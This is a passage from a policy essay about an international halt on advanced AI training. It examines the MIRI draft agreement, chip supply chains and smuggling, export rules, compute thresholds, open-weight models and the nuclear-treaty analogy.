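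Other prominent proposals also stop short of a halt. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in November for legislation that would let governments block risky training. It would also make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", opposes a general pause. The British prime minister's office said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The European Union regulates powerful models but does not ban their development.

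### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that some models released in 2025 had already exceeded. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and outline how support might grow in six stages. The September incident channel resembles a step in the second stage, while the ban would take effect only in the fourth.

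A council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members, and both would have to consent to every new decision. Each party would promise to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to stop dangerous AI development in countries outside the agreement. A party that protected an outside country, as Russia protected Syria, would therefore break that promise.

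Under the proposal, parties would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. They would need the coalition's permission to sell outsiders other advanced chips, including everything made with 28-nanometre technology or finer, such as the processors in modern phones. An outsider could therefore lose access to far more than AI hardware. It could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member countries, although the coalition could also end this access.

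A country that joined could own large clusters of AI chips, under inspection, without risking an attack. Much of this reward is relief from a threat the coalition itself would make. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's essay on outsiders also lists more ordinary benefits: use of the coalition's computers, technical help, and richer members paying part of the monitoring costs.

If pressure failed, any party could take the draft's "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, it would first try measures such as trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, a party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The party would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the action to take territory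 or change a government. The agreement's own council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for these provisions but caution that a precedent shows only that states can adopt such a rule, not that it will work.

| Provision | Precedents cited | How well they fit |
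|---|---|---|
| Two-member council | The IAEA's board; the INF and START missile treaties between Washington and Moscow | The IAEA's board has 35 members and no vetoes; the missile treaties limited only their own parties |
| Not impeding action against outsiders | Article I of the NPT | Article I forbids helping others get the bomb; Article X of the Antarctic Treaty is closer |
| Denying chips | The NPT; the CWC; the Nuclear Suppliers Group; CoCom, the West's Cold War export controls; US chip controls | Well, since all of them restrict sales |
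| Rewards for joining | The NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology; IAEA safeguards | Well, though the NPT does not threaten those who decline |
| Sanctions, sabotage and strikes | Chapter VII of the UN Charter; UN sanctions on Iran; the Stuxnet worm; the June 2025 strikes on Iran; inspections and the 1998 bombing of Iraq | Iran and Iraq had both joined the NPT |
| Action against a state that leaves | Resolution 1718 on North Korea | The Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers, not under the NPT |

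Taiwan would be a difficult case outside the halt because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China does not recognize it as a state. The authors suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections through a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

### Would an early strike be self-defence?

The draft bases its case for force on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". It argues that superintelligence would threaten every country so quickly that self-defence may require acting first.

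Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. Far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later, and training a model is not an armed attack. A defender of the draft could answer that the last chance to stop a superintelligence comes before it is finished, so a state that waited for an attack would be unable to defend itself. Israel made a similar argument to justify bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

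The draft also makes it easy to find a threat, because it presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. An outsider that trained a model on the scale of those released in 2025 could therefore become a target, whatever the model was for. The article on force refers to outsiders acting "in violation of" the agreement, although a country cannot violate a treaty it never joined.

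The parties also promise not to treat each other's Protective Actions as aggression or retaliate for them, but this promise would bind only the parties. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, they would need an outsider's consent to remove its protection from attack or its right of self-defence. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives members' Charter duties priority over their duties under other treaties, so the agreement could not excuse a party from the Charter's ban on force. Only the Security Council could authorise a strike that self-defence did not justify.

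A country that joined because it was unlawfully threatened with bombing could later argue that its consent was void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention.

The law might do little to restrain the United States and China, because both have vetoes in the Security Council. But a weak legal case would make it harder to recruit the other governments whose trade restrictions and intelligence the coalition would need.

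### Can a halt work without every country?

Although it fears a single reckless project, the MIRI group argues that the coalition does not need every country to join. It mainly needs those with many advanced chips, and most of these countries depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so if the coalition controlled new production, the stock of useful chips outside it would shrink.

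The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges several ways its proposal could fail. Countries outside the halt could improve their algorithms until they needed fewer chips, although the team expects this would take a country with few chips many years. Companies in member states could move forbidden research abroad. Foreign firms free of the rules could undercut domestic firms, which would then lobby their governments not to join. If members doubted they could stop an outside country, they might abandon the halt and race that country.

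Scher and colleagues cite North Korea and Iran as examples of dealing with defiant countries. These cases show that enforcers can impose severe penalties, but the paper's authors concede that the penalties did not stop North Korea. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea, but in their view the world might not survive one comparable failure with superintelligence.

The chip controls are therefore the stronger part of the argument. If they kept most countries from starting, the coalition would seldom need the methods used against North Korea and Iran.

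### Leaving when an outsider catches up

Finke considers what members should do if they cannot stop an outsider. In this scenario, NATO countries and China have joined a halt, while some other countries keep a smaller but real ability to develop advanced AI. Members cannot switch off one another's data centres and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke would let members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and started to build a data centre. The period is based on the fastest such construction project so far. It is short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

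The timing works only if members detect the project almost immediately. A member that gave notice one month after construction began would be freed from its obligations one month after the data centre opened. Better monitoring of outsiders would allow a longer notice period, because members would see the chips arriving before construction started.

The MIRI draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. Members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. The draft would require members to stop a dangerous outsider, by force if necessary, while Finke's clause would let them resume competing with it. Finke's approach carries less risk of war but makes the halt fragile because, as with the naval escalator clauses, one outsider's buildup could release one member, and the others would then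 have reason to follow.

### Money and researchers

In March 2026, Dean Ball raised some of the practical objections in a series of questions, which Marginal Revolution reproduced. He asks about capital controls and passports, how supporters would justify measures that are common in autocracies, and who would decide whether the conditions for ending a pause had been met.

The MIRI draft proposes a narrower rule than general capital controls. Parties would have to stop their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise helping prohibited research anywhere. Governments can write such rules. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips and some kinds of AI, but leaves most other foreign investment alone. That rule covers only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, while a halt would need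 similar rules for every country outside it. Investors could also route money through intermediaries.

Researchers are harder to control. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states", pay former AI developers to do safer work, and warn researchers that they risk arrest for crossing the coalition's limits even if they move abroad. It does not propose revoking passports, but researchers who would be arrested on returning home would still lose much of the freedom a passport provides.

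Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced work. They point to a 1990s programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Similar programmes could plausibly reach most of those few hundred. A ban on teaching or publishing would affect many more people, since millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues note that American courts have never settled whether similar secrecy rules for nuclear research are constitutional.

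Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that an uncontrolled race is the greater danger, because it could leave a handful of people in command of superintelligence. They also note that democracies already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and restrict nuclear secrets. This is a fair answer to the claim that only autocracies use such measures, but it does not show that a government would give up the new powers when the halt ended. The end date would also depend on the council, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place. Finke would instead have a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the restrictions, and would let the agreement lapse after five years unless the parties agreed on those conditions or on an extension.

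### An order run by two powers

Other members of the MIRI coalition would have little say. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore those and adopt its own without their consent. Every training run above 10²² FLOP in any member country would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and both governments would receive all the information the coalition collected. Countries outside the coalition would have no right to challenge an accusation before being attacked.

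The proposal defends this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power lies and that a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology develops. It would let the council expand. *Article XII*, another version of the clause on force, would have the council report its reviews to a conference of all the parties. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a ban on superintelligence.

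India rejected the NPT because it let some states keep nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them. An AI halt would be fairer in one important respect, because neither the United States nor China could build the banned systems. But both would keep their existing models and large stocks of chips, and other countries could not catch up. Complaints about unequal terms can change an agreement, as they did in 1991, when the United States gave up the chemical weapons reserve it had planned to keep. The countries that make essential chips and chipmaking machines, including South Korea and the Netherlands, would be in a good position to demand seats on the council.

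### Would shared fear be enough?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the fear of war "may be enforcement enough" for a halt. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and well informed. On those assumptions, they say, a race is so likely to end in war, loss of control or the collapse of democratic government that each side would rather hold back, provided it trusts the other to do the same.

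In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then the better choice if

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. This supports their claim that two rivals could make do with imperfect verification.

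The case for restraint weakens as more countries are involved. Suppose a state benefits from restraint only if every other capable country holds back, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to do so. With five such countries, the chance that all of them hold back is 59 per cent, so restraint is still the better choice. With 25, the chance is only 7 per cent, and a state reasoning this way would race. Shared fear is therefore much more likely to produce restraint if few countries have the chips to compete.

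The argument also depends on governments agreeing about the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, likewise predicts that fear will bring most countries into a treaty. But it acknowledges that a government might take the risk if that government believed AI offered a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It proposes using force against such a government and cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

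Katzke and Futerman wrote mainly about the United States and China, each of which could threaten the other with war. A small country outside the agreement would fear war only if it believed the great powers would attack it, so Katzke and Futerman's argument still relies on enforcement when applied to such a country.

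## How far the precedents apply to AI

Enforcing a halt against other countries would be much easier if they could not get the chips needed to violate it. Proposals for an AI halt treat chips much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats uranium and enrichment equipment. How well the comparison holds depends on who controls the supply, how easily outsiders can detect a violation, how long a violation takes, and how much a country gives up by complying.

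### Who controls the chips

An advanced AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, which supply data fast enough to keep it working. A few countries dominate the steps in making these chips.

| Step | Who dominates it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States (Nvidia, Google, Amazon) | Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100 of 2022 |
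| Fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits | Netherlands (ASML) | Chinese machines unlikely until after 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | About two generations behind |

The research group Epoch AI, the source for most of the last column, expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's output, which could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory.

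Nuclear exporters never had as much control as chip suppliers have now, and they took until 1992 to agree on full-scope safeguards. TSMC alone fabricates almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*), and American export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A country cut off from these chips could not quickly replace them, because new factories take years to build (CNAS 2026).

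The table shows only part of the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the full chain into 14 layers and distinguishes the countries where companies are headquartered from those where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of these activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. A coalition might therefore need one government to instruct a company and another to inspect its factory.

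The finished chips are also highly concentrated. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

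That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. If the world total is 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the figure in Stanford's report, they have about 3 million. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources that may count chips differently. American companies own some of these chips and would have to obey Washington. But 3 million is still far more than the thousand chips that are enough to break the proposed limit, as the arithmetic below shows.

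### Smuggled chips and rented computers

American export controls on China are the best available test of how well a coalition could keep chips from a country. They have kept China far behind in total computing power, but many chips have still got through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central guess is that investigators and journalists notice about a quarter of it.

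Most of the known cases involve middlemen outside China. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

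Customs records also point to chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that public statistics show about $11 billion or more of suspicious trade in 2026. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but they argue that average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit point to AI equipment.

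A company can also rent chips abroad without importing any. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be increasing China's computing power by more than 60 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including owned, smuggled and rented chips.

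A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from avoiding export limits by renting computing power from data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

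The rule sets the "significant" level at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the level equals roughly 760 H100s. That allowance may be reasonable in a commercial rivalry, but it would be too large for a halt, because 760 H100s could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's limit in 38 days.

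The rule's early effects show how much power the suppliers have. By 4 December, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks had paused loans for some data centres there, according to Nanos and colleagues. Nuclear suppliers rarely got results that fast. But chips that buyers had already installed stayed in place, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

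### What Chinese cooperation would change

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could already deny most countries the best chips without China's help. China's cooperation would matter most for stopping smuggling and cutting off alternative supplies. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so smugglers can find buyers there fairly openly. If Beijing enforced the same limits as Washington, it would close the largest known market for smuggled chips, and the existing networks would have to find customers elsewhere.

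If China stayed out, it could also undo the coalition's embargo, as it undid the Western embargo on Pakistan's nuclear programme. Huawei produces far less than Nvidia but enough to supply an outsider. One per cent of its 2026 production would match the computing power of about 8,800 H100s, which could reach the MIRI draft's limit in just over three days.

China also has some leverage over suppliers. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, it has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmakers need and provides more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use. A coalition that included China would therefore have fewer gaps and more ways to punish a supplier that did not cooperate.

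China might ask for better access to chips in return. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Washington agreed and the halt then collapsed, the United States would face a much stronger competitor. The nuclear treaty carried less of this risk, because the United States did not have to improve the Soviet arsenal to get Soviet help.

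### How long a training run takes

An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical peak. To reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, one chip would need

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 29,000 days. Developers divide the work among many chips, so 1,000 H100s would take 29 days. Sixteen of them, the most the draft would allow outside a monitored site, would take about five years. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes a hundred times as long, or 29 days on 100,000 chips and almost eight years on 1,000.

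Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. At that price, 1,000 would cost about $31 million, plus the building, the power and the network connecting them. Almost any government and many companies could afford this, so a coalition would have to rely on blocking access to the chips.

Enforcers of the nuclear treaty usually had years to act. After finding Iran in breach, the IAEA's board took fifteen months to report it to the Security Council. In that time, an outsider with 1,000 chips could complete about fifteen runs at the draft's limit. China has not managed to make its own chips at scale despite years of effort. Enforcers would therefore have much longer if an outsider first had to make its own, so the best time to intervene is before the chips arrive.

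Delay would make enforcement harder, because there would be more chips to find. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Scher and colleagues think a US–China agreement with no enforcement elsewhere would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

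### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continued, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a sixth as many a year from now.

| Start of training | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
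|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 495 years |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16 months | 83 years |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 80 days | 14 years |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days | 2.3 years |

After about two years and seven months, the model would need fewer than 10²⁴ operations, so a limit fixed at that number would allow it. If gains were only threefold a year, this would take a little over four years.

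A halt would probably slow these gains. The sixfold estimate comes from a period when companies with enormous clusters were competing to improve their methods, and the MIRI draft would ban much of that research. Small models may also have improved partly because developers trained them on the output of larger ones, and a halt would stop developers from building still larger models. Nobody has measured how fast methods would improve under a halt.

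*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise the limit, which they could lower whenever a model reached a given test score with less computation than earlier models had needed. This is sensible, but the limit cannot keep falling indefinitely. Lowering 10²⁴ sixfold each year would bring it to 10²² in the same two years and seven months, and 16 H100 chips can do that much computation in 18 days. Those chips fit in two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to look for equipment that could sit in almost any office.

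Nuclear technology also improved, and centrifuges allowed enrichment plants to be much smaller than before. But physics sets a minimum on how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. If AI training has a similar minimum, nobody knows what it is.

### Models that are already public

A halt could not take back models that anyone can download. Whoever has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model, change it and pass it on. Inspectors could confirm that Syria's declared sarin was gone by watching its destruction, but they could not rule out another copy of a model that a government had deleted.

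Open-weight models are also close to the best. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the leading one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. It is presumably further behind the strongest unreleased models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. If the US government struggles to trace these models at home, a coalition would have little hope of tracing them in countries that refuse to cooperate.

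An outsider could run these models immediately, in as many copies as its chips allowed. It could also train them further to remove safeguards or to specialise in tasks such as hacking, which takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. A limit that counted only new computation would miss most of the computation behind the result. Training DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the draft's limit, and anyone who adapts the model does not have to repeat that computation. An outsider could also use the models to look for better training methods, which would further weaken the limits on computation.

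Producing something far beyond the present frontier would be harder. It would probably take large experiments as well as a large final training run, and small clusters are poorly suited to both. The three-month lag would also not last under a halt, because it depends on developers continuing to release models. The House committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, imitators would slow down once the leading developers stopped.

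A halt would therefore leave every country with roughly the AI abilities that were public on the day it began, so a later halt would leave them with more. The November rule placed no new restrictions on model weights. It formally removed an export category covering some of them, which had been created in January 2025 and which Washington had already declined to enforce.

### Finding a data centre

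The R Street Institute argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because nobody can measure a model's abilities from its size, and permitted research looks the same as forbidden research. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, and the countries that complied did not notice.

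The comparison is fair for research but less so for large-scale training, which needs equipment that is hard to hide. Epoch AI has estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a research group can estimate the capacity of such a site, governments with spy satellites should be able to find others of that size. They would probably find them more easily than they found Syria's hidden chemical stores.

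Small sites are harder to identify. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1,000 of them use about 1.4 megawatts. A factory or large office building can use that much, and neither a satellite image nor an electricity bill would show what the power was for. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Several of these methods depend on the host government's help, which a state outside the agreement could refuse.

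Finding the chips would also not reveal how they were being used. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within a day, and it looks the same from outside. The draft would initially put inspectors inside monitored sites while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because enriching uranium leaves physical traces they can sample, but they have still lost track of Iran's stockpile.

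### What a country would give up

Countries that renounced nuclear or chemical weapons could keep their nuclear power stations and chemical industries. An AI halt would mean giving up more civilian benefits, because a single training run can produce a model usable for weapons, medical research and commercial products. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2 per cent of US GDP, and the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion. Companies would still earn something from existing models, but they made many of these investments expecting better ones.

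The United States and China, which have more than four fifths of the computing power, would bear most of this loss. A typical outsider could not have built a frontier model. It would lose the chance to buy better models from American and Chinese companies whether or not it complied, because those companies would have stopped making them. Most countries would therefore give up little by complying, much as countries that had never wanted a bomb gave up little by joining the nuclear treaty.

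The few outsiders with money, electricity and chips would face the opposite incentive. While the leaders race, an outsider that trains its own model will probably get a worse one than it could buy. Once the leaders stop, the same effort could give it the world's best model. The halt would make breaking it more valuable, so in Verdier's terms *z* would rise for these countries, which are the hardest to deter.

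Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, judges AI less suited to coordination than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions. These ratings are Dasdan's own qualitative judgements, so they are only a rough measure. The paper also draws on models in which each actor bears only a small share of the harm it causes, which makes cheating more attractive as the number of actors grows. Those models fit an outsider that expects ordinary economic and military gains from AI, but not one that shares MIRI's fear and so expects to die along with everyone else.

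### Uses and misuses of the nuclear analogy

Scholars have warned against drawing lessons for AI too directly from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general technology with uses across the economy, that private companies develop it, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the danger. The phrase "arms race" is also misleading, since most of the competition over AI is not over weapons.

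Hatz replies that many of these works do not depend on close similarity. A nuclear policy that would fail for AI is still a useful warning, and old proposals such as the Baruch Plan show that governments have seriously considered drastic measures before. The mistake is to assume that a policy will work for AI because it worked for nuclear weapons. One proposal in the review, "Chips for Peace", borrows more selectively. Its members would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Another work in the review, like Nuti, traces the NPT to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other, and it argues that the major powers have no comparable understanding about AI.

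Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in security studies, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, July 2026) that the nuclear model's red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels would suit AI. But he thinks enforcement would fail, because a bomb needs rare materials and visible plants, while AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talent that are spread across the world economy. As evidence he cites the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which was making advanced phone chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls.

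Amir is right about algorithms and talent, but his evidence on chips is weak. SMIC has made an advanced chip, but Huawei still cannot produce anywhere near a twentieth of Nvidia's output. Chips are a narrower bottleneck than uranium. Many countries have uranium ore, and A. Q. Khan's network could buy centrifuge parts from ordinary engineering firms. No smuggler can assemble a substitute for TSMC's factories or ASML's machines.

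Through this bottleneck, a coalition could control the supply of new chips, but it would have little power over the millions already outside the United States and China, and none over published models. It could therefore probably stop most outsiders from assembling clusters of 100,000 chips, but it could not count on stopping every cluster of 1,000. Whether that is enough depends on how much computation a dangerous system would need, which is unknown.

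Amir would focus on limits that each country has its own reasons to keep, such as human control over lethal force. These limits are easier to agree on because they need little enforcement, but they would not stop anyone outside the agreement from training a dangerous model.
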